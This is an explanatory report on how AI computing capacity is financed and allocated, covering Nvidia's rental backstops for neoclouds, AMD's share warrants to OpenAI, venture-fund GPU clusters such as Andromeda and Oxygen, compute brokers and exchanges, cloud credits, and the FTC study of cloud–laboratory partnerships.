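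The lender wants the cluster's yearly cash, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payments. A cluster that clears $130 million a year can therefore take on payments of up to $100 million. Over five years, those payments would repay a loan of about $420 million at 6 per cent interest, but only about $380 million at 10 per cent, so a borrower charged a higher rate because of worse credit can also borrow less.

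CoreWeave has an $8.5 billion loan of this kind, backed by a promise from Meta. It pays 5.9 per cent on the fixed-rate part, while Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5 per cent. Nishball and colleagues attribute the difference to the risk that CoreWeave builds or runs the project badly. CoreWeave was paying around 10 per cent on bonds without such a promise, so Meta's backing saves it roughly $350 million a year in interest when the whole loan is drawn. The saving has probably grown since, because Parekh reported in October that CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15 per cent.

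If rents halve in the second year, Meta still owes CoreWeave the agreed rate, so Meta bears the loss. CoreWeave is exposed once the contract ends and it has to find another tenant for old chips. A cloud that wants to serve start-ups has no customer like Meta to sign a long contract. Start-ups may have plenty of cash, but they have no credit rating and want short contracts, and lenders largely refuse to finance clouds on those terms.

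### A backstop, dollar by dollar

Nvidia's backstop programme relies on Nvidia's credit rating instead of Meta's. For about six years, Nvidia stands ready to rent the cloud provider's chips at pre-agreed prices that fall over time. The cloud provider can rent them to anyone else who pays more, but Nvidia then takes part of the revenue above the agreed price.

In an illustration by Nishball and colleagues, the floor for a GB300 is $3.68 an hour in the first year, and Nvidia takes 40 per cent of anything above it. The cloud rents out the chip for $6.75, so it keeps $5.52 and Nvidia collects $1.23. The other rows below show the same rule at lower rents.

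| Market rent per hour | The cloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | 0 |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | −$1.18 |

The last row assumes that Nvidia can use the chip or rent it out again at the market rate. If the chip sat idle, Nvidia would lose the full $3.68.

If rents fall, the cloud's shareholders bear the loss down to the floor, and Nvidia bears any loss below it. If the cloud has to rely on Nvidia throughout, its shareholders earn nothing or lose a little, but the lender still gets its money. The lender agrees to the loan for this reason, and sizes it as though Nvidia were the only tenant. It could still lose money if the cloud opens late or runs its machines badly, since Nvidia has promised to rent only working capacity.

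Without a guarantee, a new cloud company faces a circular problem. Shareholders want to see a lender and a customer before they invest, the lender wants a customer, and the customer wants proof that the company can pay the deposit on its servers. Nvidia's guarantee satisfies the lender, the shareholders invest once the loan is in place, and their money pays the deposit. The company can then look for customers who want shorter contracts. Landlords are also wary of new companies, so Nvidia has begun to guarantee data centre rent as well.

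SharonAI, a neocloud building in Australia, announced one of these deals in June 2026. It covers up to 40,000 GB300s for six years and is worth $4.88 billion, which sets an average floor of about $2.33 per chip per hour. In July a six-year contract at a fixed price cost about $4 an hour. The largest fall in multi-year rents reported in November was 40 per cent, which would bring that price down to about $2.40, barely above SharonAI's floor. Rents on another Blackwell chip, the B200, were still higher in November than in May, so few clouds are likely to have called on their backstops yet, but the margin between rents and the floors is thinner than it looked in the summer.

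### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia (2026) disclosed its commitments in its quarterly filing for the three months to 26 July, including a guarantee it signed in August.

| Commitment | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds | 36.0 |
| Data-centre leases Nvidia expects to pass to third parties | 20.0 |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | 3.5 |
| Guarantees of OpenAI's leases in Ohio | 105.0 |
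| Total | 164.5 |

The Information adds over $7 billion of shares in AI clouds to this same total to reach its tally of more than $170 billion for neoclouds. But $105 billion of that total supports OpenAI, which is not a neocloud. The shares, the rental agreements and the smaller guarantees come to about $47 billion. Nvidia has not named the companies that will take over the $20 billion of leases.

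The $36 billion is also a maximum. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers rent the capacity or its own researchers use it, and a cloud provider can stop supplying Nvidia whenever someone else offers better terms. Payments would begin in the financial year that starts in February 2027 and run past 2031. By the end of October the comparable figure appears to have been $32 billion, out of $102 billion in cloud and data-centre lease commitments, according to Tunguz. The fall may mean that customers had taken up some of the capacity, although the net figure could also include new agreements. The full $32 billion is less than two months of Nvidia's profit at its July rate.

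Nvidia publicly presented the programme on 1 July as a new way to pay. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that clouds would get large volumes of chips in exchange for part of their revenue, instead of paying the full cost upfront. But Nvidia still books its normal sale and collects its share of revenue on top. The cloud's lenders and shareholders pay for the chips, and the cloud's postponed payment is the loan it has to repay. Nvidia said it offered the programme because even long-term customer contracts had often failed to persuade lenders to finance young AI companies.

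Nvidia has already changed its terms. In October Parekh reported that it was offering shorter support for a smaller cut of revenue. On 17 November Kress, then also interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective". She wanted operators to already have a building with power and their own capital.

Firmus, an Australian neocloud, shows how much a young company can depend on this support. In June Nvidia agreed to backstop Firmus's purchase of about $15 billion of server racks, holding at least 170,000 GPUs, for a site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Firmus expects $25 billion to $30 billion from customers over six years. If all 170,000 chips run for the full six years, that works out to $2.80 to $3.36 per chip per hour, not far above SharonAI's floor. Firmus had reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion on the stock market at a valuation of $30 billion, but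 withdrew the offering in early October. It then sought at least $2 billion privately, and Nvidia, which had joined its last three funding rounds, was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more.

### CoreWeave, OpenAI and AMD

Nvidia has given CoreWeave nearly every kind of help. It bought shares in the company early, supplied it with chips and then rented some of them back in a $1.3 billion deal, becoming its second-largest customer. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a larger backstop, initially worth $6.3 billion, which requires Nvidia to buy any capacity left unsold through April 2032. Huang said in October 2026 that CoreWeave would not need a further backstop. CoreWeave's chief executive has privately blamed younger neoclouds such as Firmus for damaging the sector's reputation, according to Parekh.

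Nvidia's support for OpenAI has changed form since September 2025, when the two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In early 2026 Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares. In August it added the guarantees, which cover leases that an OpenAI affiliate will take at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, owned by the developer SB Energy.

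The campus is due to have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, built in nine phases. The first is expected in the year to January 2029. Each guarantee takes effect when a phase's lease begins, shrinks over the lease's 20-year term, and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia owes money only after certain defaults, and only for defined portions of the rent and power bills. The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay, and it owes nothing yet. Even so, the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose from 0.40 to 0.82 per cent after the first reports of the guarantees in July, according to a fund manager quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*.

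In exchange for Nvidia's credit, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. At 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, it has room for roughly two million chips of that generation. AMD can sell almost no chips there, however low its price. American officials are asking whether Nvidia ties chip supply to other purchases, and in this deal it obtained exclusivity openly.

AMD has used its own shares to win orders from OpenAI. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, OpenAI plans to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips and holds warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first block when the first gigawatt is installed and the rest as it takes more, provided that AMD's share price also reaches set levels, up to $600 for the last block. At $600, the whole package would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion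 per gigawatt. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because their stakes shrink, but OpenAI gets little unless it takes the chips.

AMD has also used backstops, and it started before Nvidia's current programme. In 2025 it offered Amazon, Oracle and smaller clouds such as Vultr and TensorWave a deal in which they bought more AMD chips and AMD would rent back much of the capacity they could not sell, for its own software work. This suggests that vendor finance is not purely a tool of the dominant firm. A challenger needs it even more, because a cloud that buys a less familiar chip runs a greater risk of finding no customers for it.

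### Wider access, or a judge of who may compete

The case for the backstop is strongest for customers whom the five-year contract shut out. Companies that run models for others, for example, would rather go without chips than commit for more than a year. A cloud with Nvidia's guarantee can serve them. Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think such a cloud could not build its cluster without the backstop. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to the lenders involved, so it gains if the market grows, but its account of what lenders demand fits the contracts that clouds were offering at the time.

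SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia's neocloud partners, including regional companies in Armenia, India, Malaysia and Africa, would finish 2026 with about 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from 3 a year earlier. This gives developers many more places to rent chips. The backstops can explain little of the increase, since Nvidia announced the first of them in June and most of the clusters they support have yet to open.

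One objection to these backstops is that Nvidia negotiates each one separately, on mostly private terms. Nvidia already decides whether a cloud gets chips, and now it often decides whether the cloud can borrow to buy them. A cloud that is refused a backstop may have to pay more to borrow. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a neocloud's borrowing cost from 5.6 to 10 per cent cuts its pre-tax margin from 14.8 to 5.4 per cent. Two equally competent clouds could end up with very different businesses because Nvidia guaranteed only one of them.

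On the same firm's figures, this power is limited. In its model, a backstopped cloud renting for a year at a time earns an annual return of 25.4 per cent, while one charging the same rents without a backstop earns 40.7 per cent because it does not share its revenue. A cloud that can borrow on its own has good reason to stay out of the programme, so Nvidia's judgement matters most for new companies, the ones the programme is supposed to help. Those companies had the fewest alternatives when Nvidia became more selective in November.

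Tunguz thinks this caution will hurt Nvidia by returning bargaining power to the hyperscalers. He notes that other customers' share of its data-centre revenue fell from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent in the October quarter. The drop is small, and it cannot show the effect of the stricter terms because the quarter ended before Kress set them out.

### Does the finance inflate demand?

In what critics call circular financing, a chipmaker invests in a customer, the customer buys chips with the money, and the chipmaker reports the sale as revenue. According to its filing, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July and earned $177.8 billion of revenue. Even if all the money spent on shares had come back as chip orders, it would have made up 24 per cent of revenue. The actual figure must be lower, because some of the companies Nvidia invested in buy no chips, and AI laboratories also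 pay for staff and electricity. Guarantees could add to these sales, because they help customers borrow from lenders without any outlay by Nvidia.

Kress has cited outside investment as evidence of demand. Venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, she told analysts, and about 70 per cent of such funding goes on computing, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's purchases of shares over about the same period were at most a tenth of that sum. Most start-up demand therefore depended on outside investors, although Nvidia's backing may have encouraged some of them. Martin found that server sellers also reported strong orders in September from customers who had no financial help.

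Financing can also act as a price cut for only some buyers. If Nvidia lowered its list price, the hyperscalers would get most of the benefit. A guarantee makes the purchase cheaper only for the neocloud that receives it, without changing the list price.

A chipmaker should be more willing to finance risky customers when it expects a surplus. Nvidia's products cost about a quarter of their sale price to make. If a customer never pays for a chip during a shortage, Nvidia loses the full price, because it could have sold that chip to someone who would have paid. When there are chips to spare, it loses only what the chip cost to make.

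*Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report from November that Nvidia's chips had become too expensive even for major cloud providers, and that some were looking elsewhere. An "avalanche" of wafers and memory was also on its way to Nvidia. According to the Journal, Huang responded by expanding finance for smaller clouds and data-centre developers, hoping to win loyal customers who would absorb the supply. Others went on to speculate that Nvidia had created an artificial scarcity to keep prices high.

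Nvidia said in August that customers wanted more than it could make. On 17 November, days after the Journal's report, it raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70 to 75 per cent. Its commitments to suppliers and others stood at $390 billion, about four times the annual cost of making its products at the July rate. Commitments of that size fit Nvidia's forecast of rapid growth, but they also fit the Journal's account, because a company that has agreed to buy so much needs customers who can pay.

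The claim that the shortage is artificial is the weakest part of the story. Clouds ran out of rental chips in the spring, and memory was short in August. At the end of July Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory, about four months of sales at cost. That is a lot, but far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips that the critic Ed Zitron believes are sitting in warehouses. Nvidia's inventory excludes chips that customers had bought but not yet switched on, however, so the figure does not disprove his claim.

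Kress told analysts in August that the risk to Nvidia "is limited" because it could move chips from a failed cloud to other customers and its commitments would not all fall due together. Her reasoning holds when one cloud fails for reasons of its own. But if rents fell below the floors everywhere, many clouds would turn to Nvidia at about the same time, and the other customers would already have spare chips.

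## Investors who secured chips for their start-ups

Nvidia's guarantees help the clouds that buy chips. In 2023 a few venture capital funds, which invest in young companies in return for shares, helped start-ups with the chip shortage by building investor stockpiles. The funds bought or leased computing capacity ahead of need and passed it on to the companies they backed. These start-ups could get chips on terms that no cloud would give them directly.

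### Why a start-up could not simply rent

*How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* (Midha and Harris, 2024) describes how the chip shortage affected start-ups. Anjney Midha was then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture firm with about 550 portfolio companies, and helped run its GPU programme. He said that before the shortage, a start-up could rent chips for six months, train a model, release it, and see how many customers it attracted before paying for inference. By 2023, a start-up had to sign for three years to get the same hourly price. Midha said a three-month training run cost about $20 million at the height of the shortage. Keeping the same chips for three years at the same rate would cost $240 million, and cloud providers were asking start-ups to commit more money than they had raised.

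Founders therefore had to guess their inference needs before they had a product, and a wrong guess left them paying for idle chips. They also had to raise more money, and to avoid giving away too much of the company, they pushed for valuations that Midha thought were too high.

Even a signed contract did not guarantee delivery. One of the firm's companies had an agreement for a set number of GPUs when its supplier told it, at the last minute, to wait another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times as much. Midha named neither company and was promoting his own programme, but he blamed ordinary market forces, not a plot against start-ups. Price decided who got the chips in that case, unlike with the three-year minimum.

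### Andromeda, Oxygen and Index

Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross announced the Andromeda Cluster in June 2023. It had 2,512 H100s and could train a model with 65 billion parameters in about ten days, according to Business Insider's *Nvidia GPUs are so hard to get* (2023). Only start-ups that the two had backed could use it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that individual investors were doing more for such companies than most governments.

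Sharing chips makes sense because start-ups train models in bursts. A ten-day run on 2,512 chips uses about 600,000 chip-hours, worth $1.8 million at the 2023 contract rate of about $3 per chip-hour. Leasing those chips for a year would cost $66 million. Few start-ups could keep them busy that long, but the companies in an investor's portfolio could take turns, fitting 36 such runs into the year.

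Friedman and Gross's fund committed more than $100 million upfront and had over 4,000 GPUs by early 2024, according to Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*. Business Insider had written that the pair bought their chips, but Upstarts Media reported that Andromeda leased capacity from CoreWeave and many others. Users included the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs and the video-generation company Pika. Even with over 4,000 GPUs, the cluster was a small fraction of the size needed to train a frontier model.

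The evidence on Oxygen, Andreessen Horowitz's programme, is more mixed. In 2024 The Information reported that the firm had secured thousands of chips and planned to expand to more than 20,000. Both claims came from one unnamed person who had discussed the programme with the firm's partners. The firm did not respond to requests for comment at the time, according to Data Phoenix's *Andreessen Horowitz shared how its Oxygen program helps AI startups breathe easier*. TechCrunch's *Andreessen Horowitz helps founders meet compute needs with ‘Oxygen’ private GPU cluster* (2024) reported that the firm confirmed Oxygen's existence that October. Midha then described guaranteed capacity at lower prices than founders would pay elsewhere. He also mentioned "compute partners", which suggests that clouds owned at least some of the chips. He gave no number of chips, so 20,000 is best treated as a reported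 plan.

Index Ventures paid Oracle to run a cluster of H100s and A100s that its start-ups used free, its partner Erin Price-Wright said in TechCrunch's *How Index Ventures jumped to the front of the AI GPU line* (2023). Index made an advance commitment to Oracle, but she would not give its size or explain its structure. The offer was for Index's youngest companies, which often did not yet know how many GPUs they needed, and Index expected them to move on to their own contracts.

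### A cluster without an investor's test

Voltage Park, a non-profit cloud, had a stockpile as large as the one reported for Oxygen but did not ask its customers for a stake. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for its 24,000 H100s, worth roughly $500 million, through his philanthropic organisation. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, a newsletter item from late 2023, gave a starting price of $1.89 an hour. Amazon's cheapest offer was about $5.40 an hour per chip and required a three-year commitment. Voltage Park first served selected start-ups, including Character AI, and planned to open to other companies, non-profits and research institutions from January 2024.

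Even at this low price, rent could cover what the chips cost. The 24,000 chips cost $500 million, or about $21,000 each, which constant rental at $1.89 an hour would earn back in about 15 months, before the costs of electricity, staff and buildings. As is usual, Voltage Park required longer commitments for larger rentals. Customers could rent up to eight chips by the hour and up to 248 on a short lease, but renting as many as 4,088 required a one-year contract.

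| Scheme | Capacity | What the start-up paid | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 2,512 H100s in June 2023, over 4,000 GPUs by early 2024 | Below-market rent | Start-ups that Friedman and Gross had backed |
| Oxygen | Over 20,000 GPUs planned, according to one unnamed source | Below-market rent, or reportedly equity | Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio |
| Index and Oracle | Not public | Nothing | Index's earliest-stage companies |
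| Voltage Park | 24,000 H100s | From $1.89 an hour | Selected start-ups, then wider access from January 2024 |

### What the funds got in return

SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* described a general arrangement in which a fund would lend a start-up 512 or 1,000 GPUs for a short period, at far below a neocloud's price, in exchange for shares in the company. *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power*, a newsletter summary of The Information's reporting, likewise reports that Andreessen Horowitz offered chips either at below-market rates or for shares. Midha's account does not mention shares as payment. A fund could also gain from lending chips for free, by winning an investment it would otherwise have lost.

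Amit Jain, chief executive of Luma AI, which makes a video generator, said the company had turned down investors who offered better financial terms because Andreessen Horowitz offered GPUs.

This could be a sensible choice for a start-up that has $20 million to spend and needs 512 H100s for three months. At $3 an hour each, the chips would cost $3.4 million, so an investor that rents them out at half price saves the company $1.7 million. But if cloud providers will only sign contracts for a year, the company has to commit $13.5 million, two-thirds of its money, and $10.1 million of that is for nine months it does not need. Unless it can sublet the chips, the shorter term saves it six times as much as the discount.

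People debated Friedman and Gross's motives from the start. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter guessed that the cluster was mainly a way to find companies to invest in. Someone writing as one of the investors replied that it was also meant to support the start-ups they had already backed. Cloud providers wanted access to young companies too. Price-Wright said Oracle would meet the next generation of customers early. Midha said that a provider that hosts a start-up's training has a good chance of later supplying its inference, which makes up most of the best companies' computing needs.

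The funds took on the risk that chips would lose value. David Cahn, a partner at rival Sequoia Capital, argued in 2024 that stockpiling was a mistake, because funds could be left with expensive hardware just as Nvidia's next generation made chips easier to get. He was right for more than a year. By October 2025, a fund that had leased H100s in early 2024 for two years at $2.80 an hour was paying 65 per cent more than the going rate for a one-year lease. Then the shortage returned, and rents on old H100s recovered.

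### Wider access, for a chosen few

Every H100 that Andromeda leased was one that another customer could not have. But Price-Wright estimated that more than 95 per cent of GPU capacity in 2023 was already promised to large companies, so the funds mostly moved chips from large customers to small ones. They also kept the chips busier than a single start-up with a year's lease could have.

But the funds also had to choose who got chips. A cloud provider chooses customers who can pay for three years, while a venture fund chooses companies that might one day be worth a great deal. That helps a start-up with a promising idea and no credit, but not a university laboratory or a company whose investors have no chips. Eric Jonas, who wanted 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, would have had to win over a particular investor before he could run anything.

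Price-Wright hoped that founders would no longer have to change how they raised money just to get GPUs. Index's deal may have achieved that for companies it had already backed. But Luma chose its investor partly for the chips, and other founders probably did the same. The chips strengthened funds that were already among the best connected in the industry. Index, for instance, held shares in Cohere, a developer backed by Oracle and Nvidia that had already raised $445 million.

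Investors also had a practical reason to share a cluster only within their portfolio. Nanos, Nishball and Patel reported in *Andromeda* that the software separating customers' work was light and that the start-ups seemed to trust each other. Strangers, particularly competitors, would want stronger separation, which takes more work to build.

### Andromeda becomes a broker

Andromeda quickly sold out of its own capacity, so its staff began phoning telephone companies, cryptocurrency miners and Dell to find more, and that search became its business. Wil Moushey, a founder whose sustainability start-up had recently closed, took over in late 2023, and Andromeda later became a separate company. Friedman and Gross joined Meta in 2025 and no longer have an active role in Andromeda. In March 2026 Andromeda raised money from Paradigm, a venture firm best known for cryptocurrency, at a valuation of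 $1.5 billion. Paradigm has invested $60 million altogether.

Andromeda now finds idle chips, tests them along with their storage and network, and rents them out without requiring long contracts. It works with more than 100 providers and had handled over 1,000 transactions by March, according to SiliconANGLE's *On-demand GPU startup Andromeda raises funding at $1.5B valuation* (2026). Andromeda's *A view from billions of GPU-Hours* argues that much of the shortage is a matching problem, with chips sitting unused in small data centres because buyers have no standard way to judge a cluster and no standard contract to sign. But when SemiAnalysis searched for chips in the spring, half the providers it asked had nothing to rent, which is evidence against this. Andromeda knows more sellers than most buyers do, but its business also depends on the claim that capacity is available.

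Moushey says that Andromeda will work with anyone and that Friedman and Gross's companies get no preference, although many are still customers. If so, a start-up no longer needs a particular investor, but it may still need a lot of money. According to Upstarts Media, Andromeda's typical customer buys $250 million to $500 million of computing a year, far more than the start-ups that first used the cluster. Moushey thinks the biggest obstacle in AI is now credit, because only "a handful of balance sheets" can support large clusters. A broker can introduce a start-up to a cloud, but the cloud or the broker still has to trust the start-up to pay.

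Brokers also have drawbacks. SemiAnalysis warned that a customer may not be able to see how much of the rent the broker keeps. Andromeda says it manages tens of thousands of GPUs. At $2 an hour, the rent on 20,000 of them would be $350 million a year, but Andromeda's annualised revenue reached only $100 million in 2025, so it presumably counts little more than its own cut as revenue. Brokers make it harder for cloud companies to check whom they are serving.

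### AMP and the pooled grid

Midha left Andreessen Horowitz and founded AMP in January 2026 to share computing power among AI laboratories. He compares it to an electricity grid. AMP reserves capacity from several clouds and meters it out to research teams as they need it. It owns no data centres or chips. Midha estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the computing power inside independent AI laboratories sits idle. Pooling would let the same chips do considerably more work if the idle periods fall at different times, but would help much less if every laboratory is busy in the same weeks.

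Members of the grid can contribute money, training data or finished models, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Liam Fedus, who runs Periodic Labs, a member that applies AI to scientific discovery, said the grid's main value was bargaining power, since data-centre operators take a group of start-ups more seriously than a single one. AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) lists Periodic, ElevenLabs and the French developer Mistral among the founding members, and Andreessen Horowitz as a partner. ElevenLabs had used Andromeda, and Index had invested in Mistral by 2023, so earlier investor networks had already helped some of the grid's founding members.

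AMP had $1.3 billion in commitments by May and expected 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, enough for about 96,000 GB300s. At July's long-contract rate of $4 an hour per chip, renting them all would cost $3.4 billion a year, so the $1.3 billion would last less than five months. AMP therefore depends heavily on its members' payments, and a company that cannot pay much has to offer something else AMP wants.

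Midha told the New York Times that the pool was for anyone who needed it. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* reported that AMP also has a venture arm. The start-ups it invests in get computing power first and at cost, and AMP sells what is left to others at "a modest profit". Midha also spends three days a week at Periodic, which he helped to set up. He may allocate chips fairly, but he has an interest in who receives them, as he did at Andreessen Horowitz.

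### Trading chip time

An exchange would go further than a broker by letting strangers buy and sell chip time at a public price. The idea appealed to start-ups early. SF Compute's founders wanted to train a music model, but no one would sell them chips on the terms they wanted at a price they could afford, so they set up a cluster for short rentals. In SF Compute's *Bay Bridge*, they wrote that established sellers preferred long contracts because these brought cheaper loans and protected them against a falling market.

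Ornn, whose index of rental deals tracked the November fall in rents, is trying to build such an exchange. It raised $33 million in June 2026 in a round co-led by a16z crypto, Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency fund. In *Investing in Ornn*, the fund complained that computing prices were opaque and negotiated deal by deal. Andreessen Horowitz had itself benefited from that opacity through Oxygen, by getting its own companies terms that others could not get. Ornn's marketplace gathers capacity from many clouds, and buyers can transfer or sublet chips they no longer need. *Liquid Compute raises $15 million to build regulated AI compute trading market* (Sunil, 2026) reported in September that another start-up was attempting something similar.

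Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans to offer futures contracts based on Ornn's index, though in June it still needed regulatory approval. Suppose a start-up will need 512 chips for three months next spring, and it buys futures now at $4 an hour. If the index has risen to $5 by then, the futures pay the start-up $1 for every chip-hour, or $1.1 million in all, bringing its net rent down to $4. If the index has fallen to $3, the start-up pays $1 an hour on the futures and again ends up at $4. The futures fix the price but don't guarantee chips. If the index rises to $5 and every cloud insists on a three-year term, the start-up has $1.1 million in cash and no chips. As Moushey told Upstarts Media, "You can't run a $50 million training workload on a financial derivative."

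Subletting helps a small buyer more directly, because a holder with chips it does not need has good reason to accept a short term. Few chips were available to sublet in the spring of 2026, when nearly everyone was using what they had, but the surplus in November has probably made many more available. Ornn also wants to solve the credit problem. SiliconANGLE's *Ornn raises $33M to help companies buy and sell AI compute* (2026) quoted Ornn's founders as saying that a data-centre operator could sign one contract covering a basket of tenants, instead of judging each tenant separately. If one start-up in the basket failed, the others would still be paying. If rents fell sharply, though, many of them could leave or fail together, and Ornn, with $33 million, is too small to cover the shortfall on a large cluster.

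## Cloud credits, and investment that comes back as cloud spending

Start-ups with no fund or broker behind them can still ask Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud credits, which can be spent only on the cloud of the company that gives them. The same three companies also invest billions of dollars in a few AI laboratories, which promise to spend billions on the investor's cloud. People sometimes call both arrangements credits, but a start-up credit is a marketing discount, usually worth a few hundred thousand dollars at most, whereas an investment can determine whose chips are used to train a frontier model.

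### Credits for start-ups

Start-ups usually get the larger credits through an accelerator or a venture fund that vouches for them. In 2024 the standard programmes offered up to about $100,000 at Amazon, $150,000 at Microsoft and $200,000 at Google, where AI companies could get up to $350,000. Credits typically expire after a year or two. They cover storage and ordinary servers as well as GPUs, and often the use of finished models, which all three companies sell through their clouds.

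A credit pays the bill but does not make chips available. Cloud companies limit how many GPU servers a new account can start, often to zero for the most powerful kind, and customers have to request more. Eric Jonas's job, 64 GPUs for six hours, would have cost about $5,400 at the $14 per GPU per hour that customers were bidding for Amazon's spare B200s in early 2026. A $100,000 credit would cover that 18 times, but it would not have got him the machines. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites a 2023 internal document in which one cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU time and could not commit to long contracts.

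Credits are also small next to the cost of training. The ten-day run that Andromeda advertised in 2023 would have cost $1.8 million at that year's contract rates, more than five times Google's largest credit. Credits suit a company that builds a product on someone else's model and needs a modest amount of computing each month. The cloud company hopes to keep that customer, because a start-up that has built its product around one cloud's databases and tools must redo some of that work to leave.

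Microsoft went further in November 2023, when it set aside a cluster of Nvidia GPUs for start-ups to use for free. Companies from Y Combinator, the best-known American accelerator, got access first. Because Microsoft had reserved the chips, this offer did give its users a place in the queue, but like Index's cluster at Oracle, it served companies that an investor had already picked.

### Three partnerships and a federal study

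Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic are far larger. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents, using a power that lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. They supplied material until September, and the commission's technology staff published the report in January 2025. To protect trade secrets, staff blacked out many passages and left out names, so the report often describes what a cloud company did without identifying it.

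The amounts below are the public ones that staff gathered from press reports and company announcements.

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Laboratory's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

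Anthropic committed to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. Judging by the documents, several respondents seem to have treated investments and spending commitments as linked, and one company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment. At least one of the cloud companies, however, said publicly that the two were separate deals, negotiated by separate teams.

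### Following one dollar

Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic is the easiest to trace. In September 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, an average of $800 million a year. For each dollar Amazon pays Anthropic, it receives a claim on Anthropic's shares. When Anthropic uses that dollar to rent Amazon's servers, Amazon records a dollar of cloud revenue.

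Amazon still has to provide the computing. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar of cloud sales costs it 60 cents in chips, power and staff. For each dollar it invests and gets back as sales, Amazon pays out $1.60 and takes in $1, so a dollar of shares costs it 60 cents. Over the whole deal, it would get $4 billion of shares for a net $2.4 billion. If Anthropic failed halfway through, Amazon would have recovered 50 cents of each dollar invested and spent 30 cents on computing, leaving it 80 cents down, but it would still own the machines. One cloud company reasoned in its own papers that it could resell or use the hardware even if its laboratory could not pay.

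That discount depends on the chips having no other use. In a shortage, Amazon could have rented the same servers to someone else for a dollar, so each dollar of shares costs it a dollar and the circular deal saves nothing. The deal may still be worth doing, because cloud companies wanted to sell the laboratories' models to their own customers and get the laboratories' advice on chip design. One also wanted to be sure that a leading developer did not train only on a competitor's chips.

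A dollar from Amazon is worth less to Anthropic than a dollar from an ordinary investor, because Anthropic can spend it only on Amazon's cloud. But Anthropic would have spent much of the money on computing anyway, and the contract gave Amazon a reason to build capacity for it. The Information reported that during the first shortage, some founders raised capital from Microsoft, Google and Amazon to get GPUs, while others wrote bots that searched the clouds' websites for available servers.

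### What the laboratories got, and gave up

FTC staff found that some of the partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones. Advertised discounts could already be large, such as Google's of about 56 per cent on some GPU servers for three-year commitments. But the study did not cover the private discounts that other big customers negotiate, so it cannot show whether the partners paid less than a customer such as a large bank would have.

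The clearest evidence of priority is the supercomputer that Microsoft built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. When Microsoft announced it in 2020, the company claimed that only four publicly known systems in the world were more powerful.

In return, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and confirmed this in 2023. At least one laboratory had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model to its own customers first. Several contracts also limited what a laboratory could share with competing clouds. Cloud companies also saw their partners' revenue figures and plans for future computing, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

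Switching clouds takes time and money, even for a laboratory whose contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's own chips were at that time available only through their clouds, so a laboratory that relied on them would have had to change chips as well as cloud providers. Amazon's chips also need their own software. Cloud providers may charge for moving data out, which becomes expensive for a company with vast training sets.

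Other developers worry that a cloud company that owns part of one laboratory might withhold chips from that laboratory's competitors, which also rent from it. In an invented example, a cloud has one free chip, its partner will pay $2.50 an hour for it, and a newcomer offers $3. If the cloud owns 12 per cent of the partner, it recovers the 50-cent difference only when each chip-hour adds at least $4.17 to the partner's value. That may happen when a lack of computing is holding the partner back, but a stake of this size is a fairly weak reason to turn away a higher bid. Amazon has agreed to cap its holding in Anthropic at 12 per cent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft had a stronger motive, since its share of OpenAI's profits could reportedly reach $92 billion.

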